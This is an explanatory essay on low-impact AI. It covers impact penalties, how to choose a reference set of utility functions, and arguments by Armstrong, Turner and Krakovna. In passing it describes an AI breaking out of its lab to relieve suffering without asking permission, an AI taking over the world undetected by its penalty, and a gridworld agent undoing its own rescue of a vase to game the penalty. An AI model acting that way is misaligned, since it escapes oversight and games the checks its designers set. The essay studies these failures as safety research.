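# Choosing which utility functions an AI should take into account, and the use of partial human preferences to do it

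## Utility functions, low-impact AI and the question of which functions count

A low-impact AI is designed to do its task while changing little else that matters. AI safety researchers proposed the idea as a way to get useful work out of a very capable system when nobody has managed to tell it everything people value. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI asked to filter the spam in one account. An AI could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, but a low-impact AI would filter the messages and leave the internet running, even though its designers never mentioned the internet.

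Everything an AI does changes something, if only the positions of some air molecules, and those changes spread and compound. A designer therefore has to decide which changes matter. One general way to specify this is to choose a set of utility functions and have the AI avoid large effects as measured by them. Researchers disagree about which functions belong in the set and how important the choice is.

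### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An agent, meaning anything that makes choices, can use these numbers to rank outcomes, and can rank gambles by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's number multiplied by its probability.

A commuter is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. The commuter values walking dry with free hands at 10, carrying the umbrella at 8 whatever the weather, and getting soaked at 0.

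- Leave the umbrella: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- Take the umbrella: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 8 = 8

The commuter should take it. Now multiply all three numbers by 5 and add 100, so that they become 150, 140 and 100. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 135 and taking it 140, and the advice is the same. This holds for every gamble. If a new function v equals a × u + b, with a positive, then the expected value of v is a times the expected value of u, plus b, and the order of the options cannot change. (A negative a would turn the order upside down.)

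Rescaling preserves the ratio between differences in utility. Carrying the umbrella takes away 2 of the 10 points that separate the commuter's best outcome from the worst, or 10 of the 50 on the new scale. That is one fifth on either scale, so the commuter should carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one in five.

The size of a utility number means nothing by itself. A drop of 1,000 on one function may be trivial, while a drop of 1 on another may be a disaster. Temperature numbers also depend on their scale, since 50 degrees is mild in Fahrenheit and scorching in Celsius. But those scales measure the same thing, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. No such rule comes with two utility functions that rank the world differently, so they have to be put on a common scale before effects can be compared across them.

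One convention is to require every utility function to take values between 0 and 1, as Alexander Turner does in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), a proposal for low-impact AI. This prevents any function from swamping the others with enormous numbers, but it is still a substantive choice. If one function goes from 0 to 1 as a table goes from scratched to unscratched, and another does so as humanity goes from extinct to flourishing, then scratching the table and human extinction count as changes of equal size.

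### The task score, the penalty and the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein give the general form of a low-impact AI's goal. With the symbols lightly changed, it is

score = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R is the impact penalty, and μ is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. Armstrong and Levinstein put a ceiling on u but not on R, and choose a task that lets the AI get close to the ceiling fairly easily. Without that asymmetry, an AI could accept a huge penalty in return for a still larger gain on the task, and the penalty would restrain it only when the stakes were low.

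R also needs a baseline to measure impact against. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* uses the world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. The comparison only makes sense if that world has some chance of being the real one, so Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the start signal has to cross an unstable gas, which very rarely blocks it. The AI then compares what it expects of the world if the signal got through with what it would expect if the signal had been blocked.

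For each action in a plan, the AI in Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* compares a baseline of waiting from that point on with taking the action and then waiting. Both versions use inaction as the standard. Under the more obvious standard, the state of the world at the start, an AI would count changes made by other people as impact and have a reason to stop them. Turner's later post *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2018) includes a test for this problem, in which an agent should reach its goal without preventing a person from eating some sushi.

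### Why the penalty needs a reference set

None of this fixes what R measures. Armstrong and Levinstein offer several options, and one of them shows the structure of the problem most clearly. Take a large set U of utility functions, and check that switching the AI on makes little expected difference to any of them. Leaving out a refinement about further evidence, the penalty is

R = the largest value, over all functions u′ in U, of | E(u′ given on) − E(u′ given off) |

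where E stands for expected utility and the vertical bars mean that gains and losses count alike. U is the reference set: the set of utility functions by which the AI's effects are judged.

In an invented example, a cleaning robot can stay still, clean by a long route around a vase, or clean by a short route past the vase's stand. The reference set contains one utility function, which equals 1 if the vase ends up whole and 0 if it ends up broken. If nobody had switched the robot on, the vase would certainly have stayed whole. The long route has a 5% chance of breaking it and the short route 60%, so the penalties are 0.05 and 0.6. The last three columns give the total score for three values of μ.

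| Plan | Task score u | Penalty R | μ = 0.1 | μ = 2 | μ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long route | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.895 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Short route | 1 | 0.6 | 0.94 | −0.2 | −11 |

The robot behaves as its owner would wish when μ is 2, but it risks the vase when μ is 0.1 and does nothing when μ is 20. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that in realistic cases the useful range of μ may be very narrow or may not exist.

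Now suppose μ stays at 2, but we replace the vase function in the reference set with one that scores how closely the room's air currents match what they would have been without the robot. If the long route, which stirs more air, has a penalty of 0.6 and the short route has a penalty of 0.05, the long route totals −0.3 and the short route 0.9. The robot therefore takes the short route and drives into the stand. This counts as the low-impact plan because the reference set scores only air currents.

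Putting both functions in the set does not help. R is the largest change on any function, so both routes now have a penalty of 0.6. Both totals are negative, so the robot stays still. A bigger reference set makes the robot more cautious, sometimes about things no one cares about.

The contrast between vases and air currents comes from Armstrong's *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019), which criticises a paper that measured impact by irreversible changes and used an unbroken vase as its example. Strictly speaking, every change is irreversible, including the disturbance of the air, so a measure that protects the vase and ignores the air already depends on a judgement about what is important. That judgement may be hidden in how the designer describes the room. If the model of the room includes the vase but not the air, the designer has in effect chosen the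 reference set, and the choice can fail when the AI moves to a setting that the description doesn't fit.

Defining R involves two further decisions. The first is how to combine the functions. If R takes the largest change, any one function in U can make a plan look bad. Turner's penalty is a weighted sum, so a designer has to choose the weights as well as the functions. The second decision is what to measure about each function. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula uses how well the function is satisfied. Turner uses attainable utility, which is how well an agent could still satisfy the function from where it now stands. Turner explains the difference with money, distinguishing the dollars a person has from the additional dollars that person could get within a year by acting as well as possible. A purchase may lower the first and hardly change the second. Some of the disagreement about reference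 sets depends on this distinction, because a set that gives absurd results with one quantity might give tolerable results with the other.

Ideally, R would need no information about human values. Low-impact AI is motivated by the fear that people will fail to specify their values correctly, and a penalty that relied on the same specification could fail along with it. Several researchers doubt that R can be independent of values. Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a measure both useful and independent of values is probably impossible, and credited the point to another researcher, Rohin Shah. She cited Armstrong's example of a bucket of water, where judging the side effects requires knowing something about what people want. Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Low impact* makes the same point with an AI told to paint all cars pink. The AI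 should not fill the world with self-replicating machines to do it, but deciding which variables it must leave undisturbed is complicated and depends on values.

If they are right, the practical question is how much information about values the penalty needs. In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested having the AI, or some other superintelligence, select a class of functions likely to contain the ones humans have or might have, and then adding a variety of others in case of gaps. They also noted that any function that depends directly on whether the AI is on must be excluded, because its value will change a lot however carefully the AI behaves.

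### Armstrong's question, and two terms to keep apart

The choice of functions became a topic of its own in 2019. Armstrong and Turner discussed it in January, and in March Armstrong published *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, which argues that no purely formal definition of low impact can work. Its main example is a utility function that treats switching on a yellow light as worse than nuclear war. Armstrong reports that people in the field seldom dispute the formal argument but think it unimportant, because they expect that finding the right formalism is most of the work and that someone can add the set of functions afterwards. Armstrong guesses, after a series of failed attempts, that defining the set is much harder than everything else, and presents both views as intuitions. A reply to the post also rejects the formal argument, on the ground that it should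 concern large effects on attainable utility rather than on utility.

The title of the March post originally had "partial" where it now has "simplified", and one of Armstrong's replies below it still uses "partial preferences". Armstrong's later work gives "partial preference" a different and narrower meaning. In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong admits to having also used "proto-preferences" and "model fragments" before deciding on "partial".

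A partial preference is a comparison that a person makes in a mental model with only a few features. *Simple and composite partial preferences*, also by Armstrong, lists examples such as thinking one painting better than another, or not liking to be punched. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes someone going to the cinema who would prefer to bring a friend. The model contains the film, the person, and the friend's presence or absence. Nearly everything else in the universe could be different without affecting the comparison, so no general rule about what this person wants follows from it.

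Simplified preferences are an incomplete account of human values. They specify which effects matter without specifying the best future. For example, part of such an account is that an AI should leave the vases alone but need not worry about the air currents. Armstrong thinks people with very different moral and political views could agree on it.

A partial preference is a fact about one person's thinking at one moment, whereas simplified preferences are something a designer gives to an AI. A designer could try to build a reference set from many partial preferences, or could arrive at simplified preferences another way, such as by writing a list by hand. In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong aims more ambitiously to combine partial preferences into one utility function for a whole person, which would go well beyond what a low-impact AI needs.

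### The order of the choices

Admitting every utility function requires no judgement about what matters, so a designer has reason to test that option first. If it does not work, the designer can next restrict the functions by their mathematical form, for example by limiting their range or what they can depend on. Listing features of the world, such as air pressures and share prices, requires somewhat more judgement, though the designer need not rank the features. Another option, based on Turner's work, is to use generic goals. *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* reports low-impact behaviour from an agent whose penalty used randomly chosen preferences. The last option is to draw on human judgement directly, by finding out what people's preferences are and turning them into functions. However the designer obtains the set, an AI using it must avoid the effects people would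 object to and still be able to do its task.

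## Why the set cannot contain every utility function

A reference set that contains every utility function spares designers a judgement about what matters. It also includes a function that describes whatever people turn out to value, so an AI with little effect on every function in the set would have little effect on anything people care about. But the set also contains functions about things nobody cares about, and functions that rank good outcomes below terrible ones, and all of them count towards the penalty.

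### The yellow light

*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* opens with a comic dialogue. Scientists at an invented laboratory announce a low-impact AI that only answers questions and has only four possible outputs. When some policy people ask what the outputs do, the scientists say that one turns on a green light, one a red light and one a blue light, and the other starts a nuclear war. The policy people protest, and the scientists explain that they can never remember whether that output starts a war or turns on a yellow light.

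Nobody would call the AI low-impact if its output started a war, but if the output turns on a light, the AI is about as harmless as an AI can be. Armstrong then defines a utility function, U_y, that reverses this judgement. It equals +100 if no yellow light is on in the room during the hour in question, and −10^(10^10) if one is, where 10^(10^10) is a one followed by ten billion zeros.

Suppose U_y is the only member of the reference set, and that without the AI the room would have had no yellow light. If the output turns on the light, U_y drops from 100 to −10^(10^10), and the penalty is the difference. If the output starts a war but doesn't change the room's lighting during the hour, U_y stays at 100 and the penalty is zero. The war is therefore the low-impact choice for any positive penalty weight μ the designers set.

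The penalty is so large that even a tiny increase in the chance of a yellow light matters. Suppose turning on the blue light raises that chance by one in a trillion, perhaps because someone may have mislabelled the bulbs. The expected value of U_y then falls by about 10^(10^10) divided by 10^12, or a one followed by 9,999,999,988 zeros. So U_y rules out the blue light too. Strictly, the war has a penalty of zero only if it leaves the chance of a yellow light exactly the same, and hardly any real event would do that.

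Armstrong acknowledges that U_y is a very stupid function, but points out that it is a possible one. It gives every outcome a number, which is all a utility function has to do. Excluding it from the reference set therefore requires a reason.

### Every useful action is the worst action for some function

The same construction works for any action with a detectable effect. If an event E has probability p when the AI acts and q when it doesn't, we can define a function that equals −M when E happens and 0 otherwise. The action changes the function's expected value by M × |p − q|, so if p and q differ, a large enough M makes the change arbitrarily large. For an AI that moves one spam message into a folder, E could be the presence of that message in that folder at noon. If no other action available to the AI makes E as likely, moving the message is its worst option under this function.

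Only an action that leaves every probability unchanged has no effect on any possible utility function. Armstrong and Levinstein considered undetectability as a definition of low impact. Their example is someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving record. If nobody today could tell from all the evidence whether this person existed, the person probably had very little impact. An AI with no effect on any possible utility function would have to be undetectable in the same way. It could not, for instance, give its owner an answer that the owner remembered. Armstrong and Levinstein also suspect that an observer with unlimited computing power and full access to the later world might always detect the AI, however careful it was.

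Using expected values stops accidental effects from counting as high-impact, but not effects the AI can predict, which include every trivial thing it does on purpose. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. Partly because of having apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and this decides the election. They argue that the breakfast should not count as high-impact, because many minor things could have swung an election that close. Expected values give this result. If nobody could have predicted which way the apricots would push the voter, the breakfast hardly changes Alice's chances, so it hardly changes the expected value of a function that scores the election result. But a set of all utility functions also includes one that scores whether the voter ate apricots, and the AI changes that from unlikely to nearly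 certain.

Armstrong also describes a benevolent utility function with a high discount rate, which is a less artificial case than U_y. A discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts for arriving later. Suppose the function measures the relief of suffering, and each day counts half as much as the day before, so that the days have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. An AI that broke out of its laboratory and began helping people at once could in principle achieve that full total. Waiting one day would lose half of it and waiting ten days would lose 99.9%, so stopping to ask permission would be monstrous by the standard of this function.

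Most people want suffering relieved soon, so the function's subject is sensible, but it discounts later relief too steeply. With inaction as the baseline, an AI is penalized for delaying others but not for waiting itself, because it would have waited in the baseline too. If it ties up a relief agency's computers and sets the agency's work back by a day, then by this function's measure it has destroyed half the value of everything the agency will ever do.

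So a designer has to decide which features of the world are important and what counts as a small change in one of them, and *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* calls for both. U_y uses the wrong features, while the steeply discounted function uses a reasonable feature but an unreasonable standard for what counts as a small change.

### Pooling absurd functions with sensible ones

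A designer might include U_y anyway, hoping that more sensible functions would outweigh it. Whether they can do so depends on how the penalty combines the functions.

The set cannot contain every utility function if the penalty is the largest change on any function in the set, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. Every plan with a detectable effect would then have a large penalty under some function. Since M has no upper limit, neither does the penalty, whether the plan is to start a war, turn on a light or file an email. This would happen even without odd functions like U_y, because the set also includes the vase function multiplied by a billion, by 10^100, and so on without end. A one-in-a-billion risk to the vase therefore has an unlimited penalty as well. If doing nothing has a penalty of zero, the AI will do nothing.

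A silly function can still dominate an average, even if the designer gives it very little weight. Suppose U_y has a weight of 10^-100, and practically all the rest goes to a function that counts how many people are alive at the end of the year. A war that killed everyone would lower the average by about eight billion, a number with ten digits. The yellow light would lower it by 10^-100 × 10^(10^10), a number with 9,999,999,901 digits, because the tiny weight removes only a hundred of the ten billion zeros.

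A designer could make the weight even smaller, but the full set also contains a function that gives a yellow light −10^(10^(10^10)), and others with even larger penalties. The weights can offset these penalties only if they shrink at least as fast as the penalties grow. Choosing weights that way amounts to rescaling the functions, so the designer may as well rescale them directly.

Suppose, then, that every function takes values between 0 and 1, and that the penalty favours none of them. To make this precise, draw the value of each outcome independently and at random, with all numbers from 0 to 1 equally likely, and calculate how far an action moves the value on average. Write x for the value of the quiet room in which the AI did nothing, and y for the value of the room with the yellow light on. For a given x, there is a probability x that y is lower, in which case it is x/2 away on average.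 There is a probability 1 − x that y is higher, and then it is (1 − x)/2 away on average. The average distance is therefore

x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2

and averaging this over all values of x gives 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. For the nuclear war the answer is also 1/3. The calculation uses nothing about the outcome except that it is a different outcome from the quiet room.

The war can even receive a smaller penalty than the light. Its consequences are hard to predict, so suppose it might lead to any of an enormous number of equally likely outcomes, while the light leads to only one. The average of very many random values is close to 1/2, so the war's expected value is close to 1/2 under nearly every utility function. The average distance between x and 1/2 is 1/4, so the penalty for the war is about 1/4, compared with 1/3 for the light.

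Satosi Watanabe proved a related result about classification in 1969. If every possible way of sorting objects into members and non-members counts as a category, exactly half the categories include both or neither of any two different objects. No pair is more alike than any other, unless someone decides that some categories matter more. Utility functions that take only the values 0 and 1 are categories in this sense. If the only outcomes are the quiet room, the yellow light, the blue light and the war, there are 16 such functions. The quiet room and the yellow light have different values in eight of them, as do the quiet room and the war.

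These calculations measure how well a function is satisfied. They do not apply to attainable utility, because a war, unlike a light, would leave an agent less able to pursue most goals, including randomly chosen ones.

### Limits on size

A designer rescales U_y to run from 0 to 1 by adding 10^(10^10) and then dividing by 10^(10^10) + 100. The rescaled utility is 1 without a yellow light and 0 with one.

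That is an improvement. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a yellow light now moves the function by only one trillionth, so the blue light is no longer ruled out, and giving U_y a small weight now makes it unimportant. But the yellow light, like the scratched table, still moves its function across the entire range, so it counts as much as any event can. Suppose a reference set contains U_y and a function that equals 1 if there is no nuclear war this year and 0 if there is, and that neither the yellow light nor a nuclear war affects the other's function. The penalties are then as follows.

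| How the penalty combines the two functions | Yellow light | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 1 | 1 |
| Average, with 50% of the weight on each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average, with 1% on U_y and 99% on the war function | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Only the last rule separates the two events, because the designer has decided that the war function deserves 99 times the weight. The designer could get much the same effect by letting U_y run only from 0 to 0.01. This also respects the bound, but choosing 0.01 would again be a judgement about importance. The steeply discounted function passes easily because its total was only 2.

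An unbounded set kept the AI from doing anything, but taking the largest change over *every* function with values from 0 to 1 leaves the penalty with no effect. An event's probability is the expected value of the function that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The largest change on any function is therefore the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any event, which statisticians call the total variation distance. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that a fully detailed description of a world includes whether the AI is in it, so any such world is impossible either with the AI on or with the AI off. The distance is therefore 1, its maximum, whatever the AI does once it is on. Subtracting the same number from every plan's score doesn't change which plan scores highest, so the AI behaves as if it had no penalty.

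Armstrong and Levinstein exclude functions that depend directly on whether the AI is on, which removes the most obvious cause of this problem. But functions of the exact arrangement of air molecules can cause the same problem, at least if the AI can predict that arrangement. A designer also can't extend the exclusion to cover U_y. The AI's output turns on the yellow light, but it would also start the war, so excluding every function that the output affects would exclude those that depend on whether the war happens.

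No limit on the numbers can do better, because swapping the values that any utility function gives to the yellow light and the war produces a new function with the same set of values. A filter based only on the numbers must accept both functions or reject both. So for each function in the set that ranks the war below the light, the set also contains the swapped version, which ranks the light below the war. Any pooling rule that treats all the functions alike will therefore give the two events the same penalty.

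### Weighting functions by simplicity

Swapping the war and the light doesn't change a function's numbers, but it may change how long the function takes to describe. A purely formal filter could therefore break the symmetry by giving each function a weight of 2^(−length), where the length is the number of bits in its shortest description. Turner's 2018 proposal uses these weights for every computable function with values between 0 and 1, though it applies them to changes in attainable utility.

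This weighting favors U_y because its program only has to check one room for light of a certain wavelength during one hour. A program for human welfare would have to find the human beings in a physical description of the world, work out how their lives were going, and weigh one life against another. Nobody has written that program. If it were only 100 bits (about twelve characters of text) longer than the program for U_y, U_y would get roughly 10^30 times as much weight. The actual difference in length is presumably far larger.

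Simplicity weights also cannot replace a bound, because a short description can specify an enormous number. Putting another "10^" in front of the penalty in U_y adds three characters, or 24 bits at 8 bits per character, which divides the weight by about 17 million. But the penalty grows from 10^(10^10) to 10^(10^(10^10)). As more levels are added, the weighted terms grow without limit, so their sum has no finite value.

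*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves a general theorem of this kind about an agent that is uncertain about its environment. The agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, and a computable function sets a lower bound on those probabilities. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any action it has not yet tried is undefined. The proof constructs a series of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than any computable function, and so faster than their probabilities can shrink. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum then have a size of at least 1, so the sum does not converge. De Blanc concludes that expected utility converges for a computable utility function if and only if the function is bounded. The theorem concerns uncertainty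 about the environment, so it applies only by analogy to a weighted collection of utility functions, but in both cases the sum can fail to converge because the values grow faster than the weights shrink.

With a bound in place, there is an argument for simplicity weighting. Turner argued in 2018 that if an action has a large impact in some objective sense, the reason for calling it large is presumably fairly simple, and many other functions will therefore share it. A nuclear war changes temperature, brightness, radiation and radio traffic over whole continents, and a short program could detect any of these changes. A yellow bulb changes much less. A simplicity-weighted penalty would quite possibly be larger for the war than for the bulb, even with U_y in the set.

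Armstrong and Levinstein have another formal measure that uses no utility functions and probably gets this case right. An ideal observer receives a growing random sample of all the data about the world at some later date, perhaps fifty years on. The measure is how much data the observer is likely to need before the evidence favours either "AI on" or "AI off" by more than ten to one. A very small sample would be enough after a war, which leaves traces everywhere, but the observer would need much more if the only effect was a light that was on for an hour, because that leaves few traces.

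Both measures track how conspicuous an effect is, and conspicuous effects are not always the important ones. An AI that switches on the floodlights of an empty stadium changes more of the quantities that a short program could measure than one that alters a single digit in a patient's prescription, and it probably leaves more physical traces that evening. But the altered digit may kill someone. Conspicuousness may be a good enough guide for a designer whose only worry is an AI that takes over the world, because it's hard to see how an AI could do that discreetly, but it is a poor guide to anything subtler.

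The weights also depend on the language used to describe the functions. A function's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and this length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. A theorem guarantees that changing the language changes every length by at most a constant number of bits. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and a change of 1,000 bits is enough to change a weight by a factor of about 10^301. A language with a one-word command for human welfare would give the welfare function a huge weight, but programming that command would require a specification of human welfare.

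*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much this choice can affect an agent's behaviour. It studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, usually with more weight on the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable way of behaving, Leike and Hutter construct a set of weights that makes AIXI stick to it. The weights favour an environment that seems ordinary as long as the agent behaves in the chosen way, but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. AIXI therefore conforms, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and never discovers that the punishment isn't real. Leike and Hutter call these weights the dogmatic prior. The environment they favour closely resembles U_y, since both attach a catastrophe to an arbitrary act.

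Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, which parallels the failure of the full reference set. A policy is a complete plan for how to act in every situation, and it is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality usually eliminates bad options, but it eliminates none over a class this broad, because wherever two policies differ, some environment rewards one policy's choice and not the other's.

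Bad weights do more lasting damage to a reference set than to a system that only makes predictions. A predictor can recover because observations lower the weight of its wrong hypotheses, and Leike and Hutter note that for prediction a change of language adds only a constant to the bound on the number of errors. A utility function such as U_y doesn't predict what will happen, so observations never change the weight the designer gave it.

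Limits on form therefore control the size of the reference set, and any workable set will probably need a bound. But they don't determine what the functions should be about. Limits based only on the numbers treat the war and the light alike, and simplicity weighting weights functions by how easy they are to describe instead of how important they are.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Armstrong and Turner discussed this in January 2019. Armstrong had said he thought a low-impact AI could not be value-agnostic, meaning designed without any information about human values. When Turner asked why, Armstrong replied that for any AI that does something useful, one can construct a utility function that ranks that useful thing as the worst the AI could have done. He said his view rested more on experience than on a full formal argument. He admitted that the example was contrived, but said similar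 problems came up all the time in low-impact research.

Turner answered that the argument "seems to prove too much". Whatever a friendly AI does for people's good, some utility function ranks it as the worst possible act, so by the same reasoning friendly behaviour could not exist. The existence of such a function does not show that an impact measure has to include it. Turner added that the designers choose the functions, so the measure does not have to withstand ones an adversary picked.

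Armstrong replied that by a friendly AI he meant one that is friendly to us, and that his example was likewise an AI with a low impact from our perspective. Turner then restated the goal as behaviour that is very likely to have a low impact on the vast majority of *reasonable* functions, and said that a bad score on a contrived function does not stop designers from producing it. Armstrong said that, in his experience, defining "reasonable" requires some of our values.

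The construction shows that no useful AI has a low impact on every utility function, but Turner is right that it doesn't show designers must consult human values to choose a smaller set. Many sets lie between "every function" and "the functions that describe what people want", and a programmer could specify some of them in a few lines. Turner suggested a set with one member, a function that records whether the AI is switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein had to exclude functions like that, but their reason doesn't automatically apply to Turner's penalty, because that penalty concerns attainable utility. The yellow light doesn't refute proposals of this kind, so someone has to examine each one separately.

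Armstrong is right that the restriction to reasonable functions gives up the original hope. People readily accept that "friendly" means friendly to someone, and that designers must say to whom. Low impact was appealing because it seemed to need no such qualification. Once the claim covers only reasonable functions, "reasonable" needs a definition, and limits on range and length of description do not provide one. But Armstrong has not shown that the definition has to come from human values. He infers this from his own failed attempts, which are some evidence but far from a proof. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* extends the same requirement to other safety properties, including corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction and shutdown. In reply, Rohin Shah said that people regularly solve problems for which a theorem rules out a fully general solution.

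Turner is right that designers get to choose the functions, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because a capable AI searches through plans for the one with the highest score. If a harmful plan changes no function in the set, it has no penalty, and the search will favour it over safer plans that do have one. A designer who leaves U_y in the set by mistake will probably notice that the AI is oddly reluctant to turn on a light, but one who leaves out the only function that registers a contaminated water supply may not notice until people fall ill.

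## Listing the features of the world that matter

A designer who cannot use every utility function can name the features of the world that the AI should leave roughly as they are. This list amounts to a small reference set that contains, for each value a feature can take, a function that equals 1 if the feature has that value and 0 if it doesn't. If the designer leaves the lighting of one room off the list, U_y is not in the set and the AI can switch on the yellow light.

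### Billions of variables

Armstrong and Levinstein call their version "twenty billion questions". The designers choose an enormous number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds count as the same if they agree on all of these facts. The AI estimates how probable each combination of values is if it is on, and how probable it would be if nobody had ever managed to switch it on. The penalty is the largest difference:

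R = the largest value, over all combinations V, of | P(V given on) − P(V given off) |

As before, the AI subtracts μR from a task score that has a ceiling.

Grouping worlds in this way avoids the problem that a complete description always includes whether the AI is on. The list must therefore exclude features that would reveal this, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. It can include the consumption of a whole county if the AI's share would be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

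The variables work as tripwires, so they can include things nobody values for their own sake, such as the rotation of Io. An AI that took over the planet's resources would be unlikely to leave billions of unrelated quantities undisturbed. The definitions can therefore be crude. For example, the stock exchange's closing number could be defined as the signal on a certain wire, whatever that wire might carry in a world with no stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to the value it would have had anyway, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it takes control.

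Taken literally, the formula becomes less sensitive to the AI's influence as the list grows. With 100 variables that each have ten equally likely values, every combination has a probability of 10^-100 without the AI. If the AI fixed 50 of the variables at values of its choice, the probability of each remaining combination would rise to 10^-50, so R would be about 10^-50, or practically zero. Comparing the variables one at a time works better, because the probability of each fixed variable's chosen value rises from 0.1 to 1, giving an R of 0.9. Armstrong and Levinstein allow other ways of measuring the difference.

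Choosing the variables and how finely to divide their values requires human judgement. Armstrong and Levinstein say they want to rule out *important* impacts, and that it matters little if the atoms of the US president end up slightly to the left. Many different lists would probably work for an AI that might take over the world, but hardly any of them would register a change to one digit in a patient's prescription.

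A broad list can also block useful work, because even the news that the AI had done something might influence economic policy and move the stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing a world in which the AI sends a message with one in which a device that produces random messages sends the same message. The AI is then not penalized for the effects of its advice, which lets it send useful advice but also dangerous advice.

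### Relative reachability

If an AI already has a model of its environment, the designer may be able to skip the handwritten list. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making states of its environment harder to reach. They write R(x; y) for the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. In the discounted version, every step on the way multiplies it by a number slightly below 1. If the agent is in state s and the baseline state is s′, the penalty is

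d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × the sum, over all states x, of max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

where |S| is the number of states. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero. The agent's reward at each step is the task reward minus β × d, where β plays the part of μ.

In a hypothetical room, a robot can stand on any of ten floor squares, and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 possible states. If the robot breaks the vase, it can never again reach the ten states in which the vase is whole, so the penalty is 10/20 = 0.5. With two vases, the room has 40 states, and the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both.

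Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break at the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken, so an agent that rescues it keeps being penalised for the difference. Under discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back. It scored 0, on a scale where 0 is this behaviour and 1 is the desired one, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. The problem disappeared with a stepwise baseline like Turner's, which restarts the comparison at each action.

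Another gridworld tests whether a penalty responds to the size of an irreversible change. The agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where the box is stuck permanently, or to a place where the agent can still move it. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, scored 0 because neither push lets the agent return to exactly that state. Relative reachability scored close to 1 because a box in a corner puts more states out of reach.

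These scores depend on a well-chosen β. For each penalty in each gridworld, the researchers tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that led the agent to best satisfy the designer's true preferences. The exact measure also requires calculating how reachable each state is from every other, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

Armstrong's objection about vases and air currents applies to this formula, even though it doesn't mention vases, because its set of states depends on which facts the designer put into the model. Suppose the model of the room with a single vase also records whether the air is still in its original arrangement. There are now 40 states, and any movement makes 20 of them permanently unreachable. The penalty for crossing the room is 0.5, and breaking the vase on the way adds only 0.25. The vase counts for less as the designer models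 more of the air. With ten such facts about the air, all of which change as soon as the robot moves, the penalty for crossing the room is 0.999, and breaking the vase adds about 0.0005.

People care much more about being able to reach some states than others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight and learning the weights from human feedback. That would fix the measure by adding information about values.

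### The bucket of water

Even a complete list of objects would not settle which changes matter, because the same change can matter to one owner and not to another. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water in front of it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. The fastest way across is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool.

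The same physical spill can be easy, hard or impossible to undo, depending on what matters about the water. If the owner only wants a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the spill by dipping the bucket into the pool. If someone had balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing it takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath the owner's husband took before he died, nobody can undo it.

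To be safe, the robot could always go around the bucket. Armstrong rejects this as a general policy, because a robot that avoids everything that would be an irreparable loss under some utility function can do nothing. In some cases, the owner also doesn't care about the water and would want the robot to kick the bucket.

In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson proposed judging a spill by its later physical consequences. If the water is meant for a nuclear reactor that will explode if the salts are wrong, the spill affects a large amount of energy, and the robot could work that out without asking anyone. This seems to work for the industrial bucket, but losing the bath water affects one grieving person and hardly any energy. Armstrong replied that what people accept as similar enough does not match physical concepts such as entropy.

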